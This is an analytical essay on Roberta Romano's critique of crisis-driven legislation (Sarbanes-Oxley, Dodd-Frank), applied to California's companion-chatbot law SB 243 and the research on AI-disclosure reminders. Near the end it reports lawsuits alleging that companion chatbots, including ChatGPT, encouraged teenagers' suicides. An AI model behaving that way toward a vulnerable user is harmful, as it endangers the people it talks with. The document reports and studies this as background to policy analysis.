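# Roberta Romano's "quack regulation" critique and AI laws passed after incidents

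## Romano's case against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2005, Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, used the label "quack corporate governance" for company-law rules that, on the evidence available when lawmakers passed them, would not achieve their purpose. She was criticizing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. She later extended the criticism to the Dodd-Frank Act and to crisis-driven financial law in general. Legislators have since passed laws on artificial intelligence after particular harms and scandals, and opponents of those laws can make the same complaint. Its strength against AI laws depends first on how well it fits the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

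### How the Act passed

Investors thought highly of Enron, which sold energy, and WorldCom, which ran telephone networks, until it came out that their accounts were fraudulent and that executives had enriched themselves through private dealings with their own firms. Both companies went bankrupt. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, also collapsed, and shareholders and employees took heavy losses.

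In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) traces how Congress produced the Act in about seven months. Hearings began in December 2001, and the Republican-controlled House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002 after a single day of debate. A stricter draft stalled in the Senate, where Democrats had a majority of one, and by early June its opponents were telling reporters that the pressure for reform after Enron had faded. Then, on June 26, the WorldCom scandal broke. The stock market was already falling, and by July 23 the S&P 500 had lost more than a third of its value in a year. Midterm elections were coming in November. Between January and July, the main television networks ran 613 business stories on their evening news, 471 of them about corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001. The Senate debated its bill for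 a week under a motion that barred most amendments, House Republicans gave up nearly all of their own version, and President Bush signed the Act on July 30.

Senator Paul Sarbanes, who drafted the Senate bill, later called the charge of haste an affront to the members who had worked on it, according to Institutional Investor's *Sarbanes Sox It to Critics of His Act*. His committee held ten hearings, and even Phil Gramm, its senior Republican and an opponent of the bill, told the Senate that "no one can object to the hearings we had". But none of the hearings dealt with an actual bill, and the committee heard from accountants and former regulators but from nobody in the wider business world that the law would bind.

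### The test

Before 2002, federal securities law mostly regulated what companies disclosed, while the states governed how companies organised themselves. Romano criticises four provisions in which Congress went beyond disclosure and told companies what to do. In the abstract of the working-paper version of *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, she calls the research literature a "metric" for telling effective reforms from quack ones. A mandate is quack when the evidence available at enactment indicates that it will not achieve its aim.

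Romano judges the Act's rules by whether research supported them, not by how quickly Congress passed them. She uses haste only to explain why Congress passed rules that the research did not support. Proof that the Senate panicked would not be enough to show that the audit rules were bad, because a legislature can pass a sound rule in a week, and years of study don't guarantee a useful one.

Romano's critique depends on the research having been available at enactment, but she is inconsistent about how much of it was. In the abstract, she describes the research as available while Congress was legislating. In the article, she concedes that much of it was not, and claims only that there was enough on two of the four mandates to give legislators pause. She makes the same concession in *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), her shorter version for the magazine *Regulation*. The dates in her footnotes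 support the narrower claim. Seven of the 16 audit committee studies she counts are dated 2003 or 2004, as are 13 of the 25 studies of non-audit services. Several papers had circulated earlier as manuscripts, so the dates somewhat overstate how much was unavailable, but a Senate aide researching the subject in the spring of 2002 would have found much less than Romano assembled.

### The evidence on the four mandates

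An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor. The Act requires every member to be independent, which means taking no fees from the company except for serving as a director and having no other affiliation with it. In theory, such directors gain nothing from inflated profits. Of the 16 studies Romano reviews, four tested for a link between full independence and company performance, and the other 12 tested for a link with accounting misconduct, such as fraud or accounts that a company later had to restate. Ten found no benefit from full independence, one had mixed results, and five found a benefit, though Romano rejects three of those five for faulty methods. A few studies did suggest that a director with financial expertise helps, but the Act only requires companies to disclose whether they have one.

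Ten studies found no gain from independent audit committees, but failing to detect a gain does not show that there is none. Romano rightly points out that well-run firms may choose good committees, in which case even the favourable findings prove little about a mandate. But selection can also hide a benefit. If firms in trouble appoint independent directors to reassure investors, the comparison will make independence look useless. The mandate also mattered less than it sounds, because the stock exchanges had required fully independent audit committees since 1999, with some exceptions.

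Her case is much stronger on non-audit services. The Act bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies they audit, including designing financial computer systems and valuing assets. The worry was that an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract would approve doubtful accounts. Nineteen of the 25 studies did not support the ban. Fifteen showed no connection between such services and audit quality, one showed none where the auditor was among the five largest firms, and three showed better audits. Of the remaining six, the best known was a 2002 paper by Richard Frankel and colleagues, and its result disappeared when other researchers refined the model. Policymakers in Washington also had good reason to know of a field study published in 2000, two years before the Act. It was conducted by the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the accounting profession's oversight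 board had created at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The panel reviewed 126 audits in depth, including 37 in which the auditor had also sold other non-tax services. The reviewers found no case of harm, and they thought the extra work had improved the audit in a quarter of the 37.

Congress had no research to ignore when it banned company loans to executives. State law had long allowed such loans, and scholars had not found the practice worth arguing about. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and other scandal-hit firms had borrowed heavily from their companies, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Romano relies on one 2004 study, by Kuldeep Shastri and Kathleen Kahle, who found that most loans in their sample helped managers buy shares in their own firm, which should give managers a stake in doing well by shareholders. The effect was small, since a loan for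 a hundred shares left the manager holding only eight more on average. Romano still calls the ban "self-evidently a public policy error", but a single study published after the Act is too little evidence for that claim. Her better argument is that if Congress forbids one form of pay, firms will replace it with another that costs them more, since otherwise they would already have chosen it. This may well be true, but it is reasoning about incentives rather than the kind of evidence her test calls for.

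The last mandate requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that its reports contain no material misstatement, and to take responsibility for its internal controls, the procedures that keep the books accurate. Romano cites two studies of how share prices responded to a similar order that the SEC issued to the largest firms in June 2002. Investors did not react in one study, but in the other, the shares of bank holding companies that certified early rose. She is right to draw no firm conclusion. Congress could not have seen either study before passing the Act, because the earlier one is dated November 2002. The certification rule is therefore undecided by her own test, and I think the loan ban is too, strictly speaking.

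Robert Clark of Harvard reviewed much of the same literature that year in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005). He judged the studies on audit practices and board independence "fairly inconclusive or negative", which is milder than "quack" and probably a fairer description of the studies as a whole. He expected the Act's new disclosure rules to do some good.

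Romano argues that the Act's rules were harmful as well as useless. She cites a survey from January 2004 in which companies projected their spending on the internal-control rules. Those with revenues above $5 billion expected to pay $2.9 million each for consultants, software and extra audit fees, and those with revenues under $25 million expected to pay $222,200. As a share of those revenue thresholds, the small firms' projected spending was about fifteen times higher. Romano warns that only ten small firms answered, 3 percent of those the surveyors approached, and that some of the cost may have been a one-off. But she cites other early studies, on directors' pay and on companies leaving the stock market, in which the Act burdened small firms more. She does not discuss the mismatch between her evidence on costs and her evidence on effectiveness. The large compliance costs come from certification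 and internal controls, where her evidence on effectiveness is weakest, and she gives no comparable figure for the ban on non-audit services, the mandate least supported by research.

### Where the mandates came from

To explain how such rules got into the Act, Romano uses two concepts from the political scientist John Kingdon's work on how proposals reach the legislative agenda. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that promotes a ready-made proposal and waits for a chance to get it adopted. A policy window is a short period, often after a shocking event, when a stalled proposal can pass.

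Arthur Levitt fits the description closely. As SEC chairman in 2000, he tried to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, but settled for a partial rule after the accounting profession rallied Congress against him. When accountants pointed out that the panel had found no damaged audits, the SEC replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". Two years later, Arthur Andersen had collapsed, the profession had lost its support in Congress, and Senate Democrats turned for advice to Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner. Turner also proposed executive certification and ending the exceptions in the audit-committee rules.

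The ban on executive loans had a stranger history. Richard Breeden, another former SEC chairman, suggested that companies disclose loans to executives and put large ones to a shareholder vote. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about it, and only one wanted a ban. His bill required disclosure. President Bush then called on company boards to stop such loans in a speech on Wall Street. Three days later, Senator Charles Schumer offered a ban as an amendment, which the Senate accepted without debate or a recorded vote. The ban looks more like improvisation than a proposal whose supporters had waited years for a chance to pass it.

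Romano's count of the Senate speeches supports her claim of inattention for three of the mandates. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill, six mentioned loans, eight audit committees and nine certification, mostly in lists of provisions they liked. But 21 discussed the non-audit ban, as many as discussed the new regulator for auditors. The ban had the most evidence against it of the four mandates, yet Congress debated it most and had already fought over it two years earlier, so shortage of time is a poor explanation for its adoption. The scandals had changed whom Congress believed. Across 17 hearings, only five of 63 witnesses referred to any data on the issue, and the only study a member of Congress mentioned, the Frankel paper, favoured the ban.

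Romano rejects the idea that the mandates were meant as a symbol to reassure the public, whether or not they worked. Clark reports that some thoughtful participants cared most about restoring public trust, and he remarks that even placebos can relieve illness. Romano argues that legislators who wanted a symbol would have boasted about the mandates, but they boasted about longer prison sentences instead.

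### What she left out, and what she proposed

Romano's argument covers only four provisions, a small part of a large statute. It doesn't support a verdict on the whole Act, although her title may lead people to read the article as one. She leaves out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the new body that oversees auditors, and the rules on disclosing off-balance-sheet transactions, because neither regulates a company's internal organisation. She also leaves out the rule that makes executives forfeit bonuses after a serious misstatement, because of a lack of useful research.

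Romano's quickest remedy would be to turn the Act's mandates into defaults that shareholders could vote to drop. The SEC could do this under its existing powers, though she doubted that it would. She preferred to return all but the certification rule to the states. No state had imposed any of these mandates, and a state with bad rules loses companies, and their fees, to other states. Judge Frank Easterbrook took the same side in a speech reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Sarbanes-Oxley's Ill Effects Show Cost of Government Regulation*, arguing that investors lose when mandatory federal rules turn out to be bad. Romano also briefly suggested that emergency laws should lapse unless Congress reviews and renews them. The opt-out would be least effective at a firm like Enron, whose shareholders admired its managers until the fraud came out and would presumably have voted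 as the managers advised.

### The replies and the later record

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, grants that Congress acted in a rush and that the drafting was uneven, but credits the Act with real improvements, including the separation of auditing from consulting and stronger audit committees. He argues that the academic critics' fury came from their theory of the company as a "nexus of contracts", a web of voluntary bargains that regulators should mostly leave alone. That may explain the tone of the criticism, but it doesn't rebut the findings of the 19 studies out of 25. Brown also accepted that nobody yet had definitive data on whether some provisions cost more than they were worth, which is as much a problem for his side as for Romano's. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, contest the claim that Congress did substantial harm by legislating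 in haste. The question of harm needed years of experience to settle, and it is separate from whether the mandates worked, since a rule can fail without doing much damage.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 papers on the Act from accounting, finance and law. It cites surveys in which informed parties said the Act had improved financial reporting. Direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, as Romano had argued from the early surveys and studies, but they declined over time as regulators changed how they applied the Act. *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (The D&O Diary, 2014) summarizes the review's overall finding that many of the dire consequences critics predicted did not occur, but that it is still hard to show that the Act has been beneficial on balance.

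One of Romano's predictions was that companies would avoid American stock markets, with some foreign firms leaving for London and some small firms staying private. Brown, in *Jonathan Macey and SOX*, a later reply to another Yale critic, objects that the fall in new American listings began before the Act. EY's *SOX at 15* (2017) adds that restatements of company accounts have become less severe. EY is a big audit firm that earns money from the work the Act requires, so its favorable view calls for some caution. But it also acknowledges that concern about the internal-control rules led Congress to ease requirements for small and newly public companies in 2012.

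Romano's history of the Act has held up well, and so has her warning about small firms. Her judgment on the ban on non-audit services still looks sound given the evidence available in 2002. The loan ban and the certification rule never met her test for quackery, and the wider damage she feared is unproven. The later reviews can't settle the argument over each mandate, because Coates and Srinivasan assess the whole Act, including the audit regulator that Romano left out of her critique. Company accounts could have improved because of that regulator even if the ban on non-audit services contributed nothing.

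## The claim that laws passed in a crisis are usually bad

One flawed statute can't show that crises tend to produce flawed statutes. Romano made that broader claim after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the global financial crisis that began in the American mortgage market. She calls it the iron law of financial regulation, and Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, states it as four premises:

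1. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened.
2. It therefore adopts off-the-rack solutions, which often fit the problem badly.
3. The laws are bound to have flaws, because financial markets keep changing.
4. The laws are then hard to revise or repeal, because so many bodies can block a change.

Each crisis therefore adds new rules on top of the old ones, and she argues that the whole becomes less effective as it grows.

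### What she found in Dodd-Frank

Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, counts 848 pages in Dodd-Frank, 66 in Sarbanes-Oxley and 37 in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. Opponents of Dodd-Frank often put it at 2,319 pages, as Bainbridge (2011) does in *Dodd-Frank*, but that figure comes from a double-spaced print. Length is weak evidence that a law is bad, because a long statute may cover many subjects.

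Her points about the laws' content are better. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guaranteed mortgages, had bought large amounts of risky mortgage securities, and the government had to take them over in 2008. Dodd-Frank did nothing about them. Yet it required companies to report their use of minerals from conflict zones, their payments to foreign governments for oil and gas, and the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's, none of which had anything to do with the crisis.

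Where Congress did address mortgages, Romano thinks it misread the cause. It made firms that bundle riskier home loans into securities keep 5 percent of them, so that the firms would share in any losses. But many of these firms had already kept large amounts of such securities, and the losses threatened to bankrupt them. If she is right, requiring banks to keep more of the risk could make them more likely to fail.

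Congress left most of the detail to regulators. Four years later, all 280 of the Act's deadlines for new rules had passed, and regulators had missed 45 percent of them. They had finished 52 percent of the 398 rules the Act required and had not proposed 24 percent. Romano infers that Congress had given them badly designed tasks. But she also attributes the delay to intensive lobbying by the affected firms, and to that extent the missed deadlines are evidence of industry influence rather than bad drafting. The delay also gave regulators time to learn what Congress had not known in 2010. Romano doubts that Congress intended this, since no agency could study so many subjects properly on the timetable Congress set. She suspects that legislators delegated so much to have someone to blame later.

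### Whether crises drive the major laws

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010 and classed 10 as crisis-driven and 15 as not. This contradicts her 2014 statement that major financial laws are "invariably" crisis-driven. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a banking crisis or within two years of the end of one. Those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often in them as at other times. She now makes the narrower claim that Congress always answers a financial crisis with legislation and that crisis-driven laws add more regulation than others do.

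Sarbanes-Oxley is not among the 25 because it applies to public companies in general, not specifically to banks. It may fit the pattern better than those 25 do. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge (2022) used a citation-based method to rank statutes and found that crises explain the timing of major securities laws well, but the timing of banking laws much less well. Romano considers their list of banking laws unsuitable for testing her claim.

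To compare the two groups of laws, she counted words that impose duties, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". Crisis-driven laws contained an average of 1,220 such words, and the others 339. She also counted these words in federal banking regulations over the past century. In a conference presentation, *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), she reports that the count grew by about 12 percent a year during the Great Depression and its aftermath, and by 11 percent a year from 2007 to 2012. But it grew by only 2 percent a year around the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, which produced six of her ten crisis-driven laws, and by 10 percent a year between 1961 and 1976, when there was no banking crisis.

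The economist Francesco Trebbi responded at the same conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"* (2024), he compares word counts with a measure of what companies spend on compliance, and argues that the counts cannot distinguish deregulation from regulation. He also points out that if currency and inflation crises are included, the United States was in some kind of financial crisis for 32 of the 102 years from 1915 to 2016. His most serious objection is that Romano cannot prove a provision unsuitable without working out what a suitable one would have been, which she does not attempt. She also does not allow for the possibility that legislators learn from a crisis and respond sensibly. Romano concedes in the 2024 paper that the iron law does not imply that more regulation is ill-judged. Her figures therefore support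 the claim that crisis-driven banking laws are bigger, but not that they are worse.

Her later paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, examines procedure, which bears more directly on the quality of laws. Crisis-driven bills often get no legislative hearing, and the House often debates them under rules that restrict amendments, whereas it usually takes up other important banking bills under open rules or by unanimous agreement. This is good evidence that Congress deliberates less in a crisis, but Romano's own comparison with international bank regulation suggests that more deliberation may not produce better rules.

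### Slow rules that also failed

The Basel accords are agreements among central banks and bank supervisors on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Negotiators began Basel II, the second accord, in 1998 and approved it in 2004. No crisis in their own countries' banks had prompted them, they had far more technical knowledge than Congress, and the media were not pressing them to hurry. Yet Romano argues that the accords helped cause the global financial crisis. The accords required less capital for assets that the negotiators classed as safer. Under the first accord, for example, a bank typically needed $8 of capital for a $100 business loan but only $4 for a $100 home mortgage. Banks around the world therefore had the same reason to hold mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, and when these lost value, the banks got into trouble at the same time.

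Romano gives two main explanations. One is politics, since Japanese, American and European negotiators each won favourable treatment for a type of asset they wanted to count as capital. The other is dynamic uncertainty, which means that the regulated parties change their behaviour in response to the rule. She takes the term from research on terrorism. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, may well choose another target when guards protect the first one. Banks likewise shift their business towards whatever the rules treat most leniently, so a rule can create a risk that did not exist when regulators wrote it.

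Neither explanation depends on how quickly a rule was written. Banks will adapt to a rule whether it took six weeks or six years to write, and the slower rule may be out of date sooner because the market changes during the talks. Dynamic uncertainty is a good reason to review all financial rules regularly, but it is no reason to expect crisis-driven laws to be worse than others.

The laws of the 1930s are a more mixed case. In 1932, more than two years after the stock market crash, the Senate began a long investigation of Wall Street, which was still under way when Congress passed the Securities Act and Glass-Steagall in 1933. By the time Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, it had heard about two years of testimony. Romano counts Glass-Steagall among the flawed laws that took decades to undo, so in her view the long inquiry did not make it a good law. But both 1933 laws passed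 in the first months of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, during a banking emergency, and a defender of the iron law could fairly say that Congress rushed them despite the inquiry.

### Ready-made proposals

The internal-control rules in Sarbanes-Oxley are an example of an off-the-rack solution. Congress copied them from a 1991 law under which banks report on their controls to their supervisors, and Romano says nobody analysed whether the same rules would suit public companies of every size. The SEC expected compliance to cost about $91,000 on average. According to a 2005 survey that Bainbridge cites, the first year cost large companies $7.3 million and medium-sized ones $1.5 million.

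But an old proposal is not necessarily a bad one. Its drafters had no deadline, and its opponents have had years to find its faults. If Congress has to act within weeks, it may do better with a proposal that experts have already debated than with one a senator thought of that month, which is roughly how the ban on executive loans came about. Romano's complaint about recycled proposals is hard to reconcile with her complaint about haste, because recycling lets a hurried legislature benefit from earlier thought. The main fault in the internal-control rules was that nobody asked whether they suited the problem.

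Peter Conti-Brown and Brian Feinstein doubt that ready-made proposals often pass intact. In 2021, they published case studies of seven major financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief law of 2020, and found that the original proposals usually changed a great deal as supporters built a majority. They also found that close elections and a large bank merger could, like crises, set off major legislation. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, call this work important but note that some of the laws loosened regulation or mainly spent money, and that others came from a Congress that worked quite differently. The case studies are therefore better evidence that proposals change before they pass than that Congress today can easily impose new rules on banks.

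### Hard to repeal and hard to pass

Romano has good evidence for status quo stickiness, the difficulty of changing a law once it has passed. A repeal needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, and a committee can stop it before any vote. Congress did not repeal Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking until 1999, although Romano says there was broad agreement long before then that it was flawed. Congress took eight years to exempt just the smallest firms from Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that an auditor check their internal controls. Companies that have already paid to comply may also stop wanting repeal. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business."

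Crisis laws do sometimes change. In 2018, after midsized banks lobbied for it, Congress loosened Dodd-Frank's rules for all but the very largest banks, and as Gould and Van Loo report, both chambers passed the change by wide margins. A bigger problem for Romano's argument is that the obstacles to repealing a law also make it hard to pass one. She would like Congress to wait until experts agree on what went wrong, but by then a bill may no longer be able to pass. The Senate's draft of Sarbanes-Oxley might well have failed without WorldCom. Her objection to haste is strong if waiting would produce a better law two years later, but weaker if it would produce no law, since even a clumsy one may be an improvement.

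John Coffee of Columbia Law School thinks the alternative to a law passed in a crisis is usually no law. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes investors as a "latent group", meaning they share an interest but are too scattered to organise around it, while banks are always organised. Only a catastrophic market collapse gives reformers enough public support to beat the banks, and once public anger fades, the industry gets the rules weakened. Coffee expects financial regulation to rise and fall like a sine curve.

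Romano replies that business faces well-funded opponents in calm times too, including labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers. By one count, nine of the 15 largest campaign donors between 1989 and 2014 were unions and only three were corporations. Business is also often divided, as large and small companies were over Sarbanes-Oxley. This weakens Coffee's picture of a defenceless public, but it doesn't show that the organised groups represent ordinary investors, and Romano says that their aims can be "deeply problematic". Some of her evidence also supports Coffee. She attributes the omission of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to their political connections, and part of the delay in Dodd-Frank's rules to lobbying. She also disputes his sine curve, pointing out that the number of binding words in banking regulations has risen almost continuously since the 1920s. But a regulator can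 weaken a rule without lowering that count, by adding exceptions or failing to enforce it.

Gould and Van Loo reach a conclusion like Coffee's by looking at Congress. A law to prevent a future disaster imposes immediate costs on firms that know they will bear them and can afford lobbyists. Its benefits are spread across the public, arrive after the next election, and are hard to trace to any law, since voters rarely notice when a crisis has been prevented. Gould and Van Loo therefore expect Congress to pass too few preventive laws on finance, climate change, biotechnology and AI. They advise Congress to go further than seems necessary when a crisis gives it the chance, for example by setting minimum standards that agencies may raise but not lower.

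Romano wants crisis laws to be provisional because their mistakes will last, while Gould and Van Loo want them to be strong because the next opportunity may be decades away. Both views start from the fact that Congress seldom revises financial law. They disagree about whether bad rules or missing rules do more damage, which neither side has measured. Congress may pass too few preventive laws and also design them badly, in which case both sides are right.

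### The drug amendments of 1962

One crisis law in drug regulation has a much longer record. In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the American drug industry. He was mainly concerned with high prices, but pharmacologists also told his committee that companies were selling medicines with little evidence that they worked. In 1961, Kefauver introduced a bill to limit drug patents and make companies prove that their products were effective. By June 1962, his opponents in the Senate had stripped out much of it.

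In July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere had taken it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The news revived Kefauver's bill, which Congress passed unanimously in October. The final version required proof that drugs were effective but left out the limits on patents.

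Requiring proof that drugs work would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The drug harmed unborn children, and Kelsey had blocked it under a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety. Other parts of the 1962 law addressed the problem more directly. Under the old law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time, but Congress now required the agency's approval. The new law also required researchers to get patients' consent in drug trials, with some exceptions. This mattered because the manufacturer had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug, and many of their patients did not know it was experimental.

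Supporters of the law can point to the FDA's review of drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. Under the new standard, the FDA found about a thousand of roughly 3,400 products ineffective. The law also made the controlled trial the normal way to test a medicine, so doctors could rely less on the manufacturer's word.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. The number of new drugs introduced fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many would have been introduced without it and concluded that the law accounted for the whole drop. He also found that ineffective new drugs had only a small share of the market before 1962, so there was little waste for the law to remove. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

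Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that counting drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a major advance. A later comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s, found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. The law therefore probably slowed innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought. His calculation also leaves out much of the value of reliable evidence, which helps doctors choose among drugs that work.

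The main new rule in the 1962 law, the efficacy rule, rested on more than two years of hearings and dealt with a real problem. The iron law would still predict a bad statute, because the 1962 law came out of a scandal, the efficacy rule did not address the harm in that scandal, and the law is still in force. Without thalidomide, Congress would probably have passed a much weaker bill or none at all.

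## Whether AI laws passed after incidents fit the argument

Romano makes her argument only about "major U.S. financial regulation", and nobody appears to have applied it to AI law by name. Applying it to AI law therefore means inferring from her premises.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the argument about AI that is closest to Romano's. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a cycle in which new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. The Catholic Church, for example, hailed the printing press as a "divine art" before it feared for its authority. Dickinson thinks fearful legislators protect established firms and discourage experiments. He would leave most new harms to the common law, the general rules on matters such as fraud and negligence that judges develop case by case.

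Dickinson and Romano agree that legislators know too little when they act and that their mistakes last. But Dickinson blames the novelty of the technology rather than crises, as Romano does, so he would distrust a law on a new technology even if the technology had harmed nobody. He also distinguishes less among laws, since he starts with a presumption against technology statutes in general, while Romano's test clears a rule that research supports.

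Other scholars worry more about acting too late. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) reports that many scholars of online platforms see a warning in Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. They think lawmakers harmed society by leaving a new industry unaccountable. Section 230 doesn't fit either side's argument well, because it was an early statute about a new technology and it blocked claims that people might otherwise have brought under the common law.

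American steamboat law is a better example of useful crisis legislation. In April 1838, the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspectors to check that boilers were safe, but it didn't define "safe". In 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, Congress passed a much more detailed law requiring pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. In 1871, it created a federal inspection service, whose duties the Coast Guard still performs. The first law was poor, as Romano would predict, but later disasters led Congress to fix it. That took 33 years, during which an explosion on the overloaded *Sultana* killed more than 1,700 people in 1865.

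### California's companion-chatbot law

A companion chatbot is a program that talks like a friend or partner and keeps up the relationship across conversations. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself on February 28, 2024, after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. California legislators introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited Setzer's death as a reason for it.

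Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on April 11, 2025, while the bill was in the Senate. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Dark Side of AI*, they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on September 10, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13.

SB 243 is clearly a post-incident AI law, but it wasn't especially hasty. Newsom signed it more than 19 months after Setzer's death and eight months after its introduction, whereas Congress went from its first hearings to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in about seven months. The bill also became weaker in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which required reminders for users of all ages, outside audits, and steps to stop chatbots from handing out rewards at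 unpredictable intervals. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) records that the Assembly dropped the audits and "significantly" narrowed the rest. On the day he signed the bill, Newsom vetoed a stricter one that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. The WorldCom scandal had ended the chances of a milder Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but California enacted the milder bill even with a new lawsuit in the news.

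As the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets out, operators of companion chatbots must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would take it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
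- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them of this at least every three hours and suggest a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027.

Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and has no expiry date.

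### The evidence on reminders

The case for the three-hour reminder is that teenagers will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it is a machine. Legislators seem to have had no study that tested this. The Judiciary Committee's 14-page analysis quotes news stories, an essay on addictive AI and a document from OpenAI, but no research on reminders. Supporters did have some expert backing, though a recommendation from experts isn't evidence that the measure works. UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025) notes that the American Psychological Association had issued a report on AI and adolescents on June 3, 2025. The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) says the association's advice on AI encouraged developers to build in regular reminders.

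The existing research addressed a related question, whether users know what they are talking to, and was discouraging. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion app. Some felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. A reminder might help users who really believed this, but many people grow attached without making that mistake. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness" in which users know that the chatbot cannot care for them and feel connected to it anyway. One Replika user wrote that the chatbot made them happy even though they knew "in the back of my head that she's an AI".

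Setzer's own case should have raised doubts about reminders. The committee quoted his last messages from a *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, who also reported that every chat had a disclaimer above it that everything the characters said was made up. A fixed disclaimer is easier to ignore than a notification, so this doesn't prove that reminders fail, but it was a good reason to ask for evidence.

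In February 2026, four months after the law passed, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, two of the researchers behind the Replika study, published an opinion paper against mandatory reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, and confiding deepens attachment. Reminders could therefore strengthen the bond they are meant to weaken, and could also make a lonely person feel lonelier. The researchers worry most that a user who is told the chatbot isn't part of this world may want to leave this world too. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

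That paper draws on studies of how people use chatbots, not on a trial of reminders, and the worst case it describes is speculative. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a literature review based on similar evidence, argues instead that operators may need to repeat disclosures, including during emotional exchanges, because a single disclosure may not prevent attachment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most dangerous in those exchanges. A trial could settle the disagreement, but nobody appears to have run one.

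The best recent figures come from an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which participants discussed public policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Afterwards, 98 percent of the 509 people who saw no label knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, compared with 99 percent of those who saw a label, so the label added little to what people knew. But these were survey participants in a single conversation about policy, and a teenager who has talked to the same companion app character for months may react differently. Participants were also less easily persuaded when they knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Companion apps might do more good by disclosing something users don't know, such as how the product tries to keep them talking.

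By Romano's test, the reminder is undecided, like the certification rule in Sarbanes-Oxley. The indirect evidence counts against telling users that the chatbot is not human. It has no bearing on telling them to take a break, which might help even someone who was never confused, and it does not count against the crisis referrals, which address suicide much more directly. The law will not produce the missing evidence on whether reminders change anyone's behaviour, because operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, and the reports may contain nothing else.

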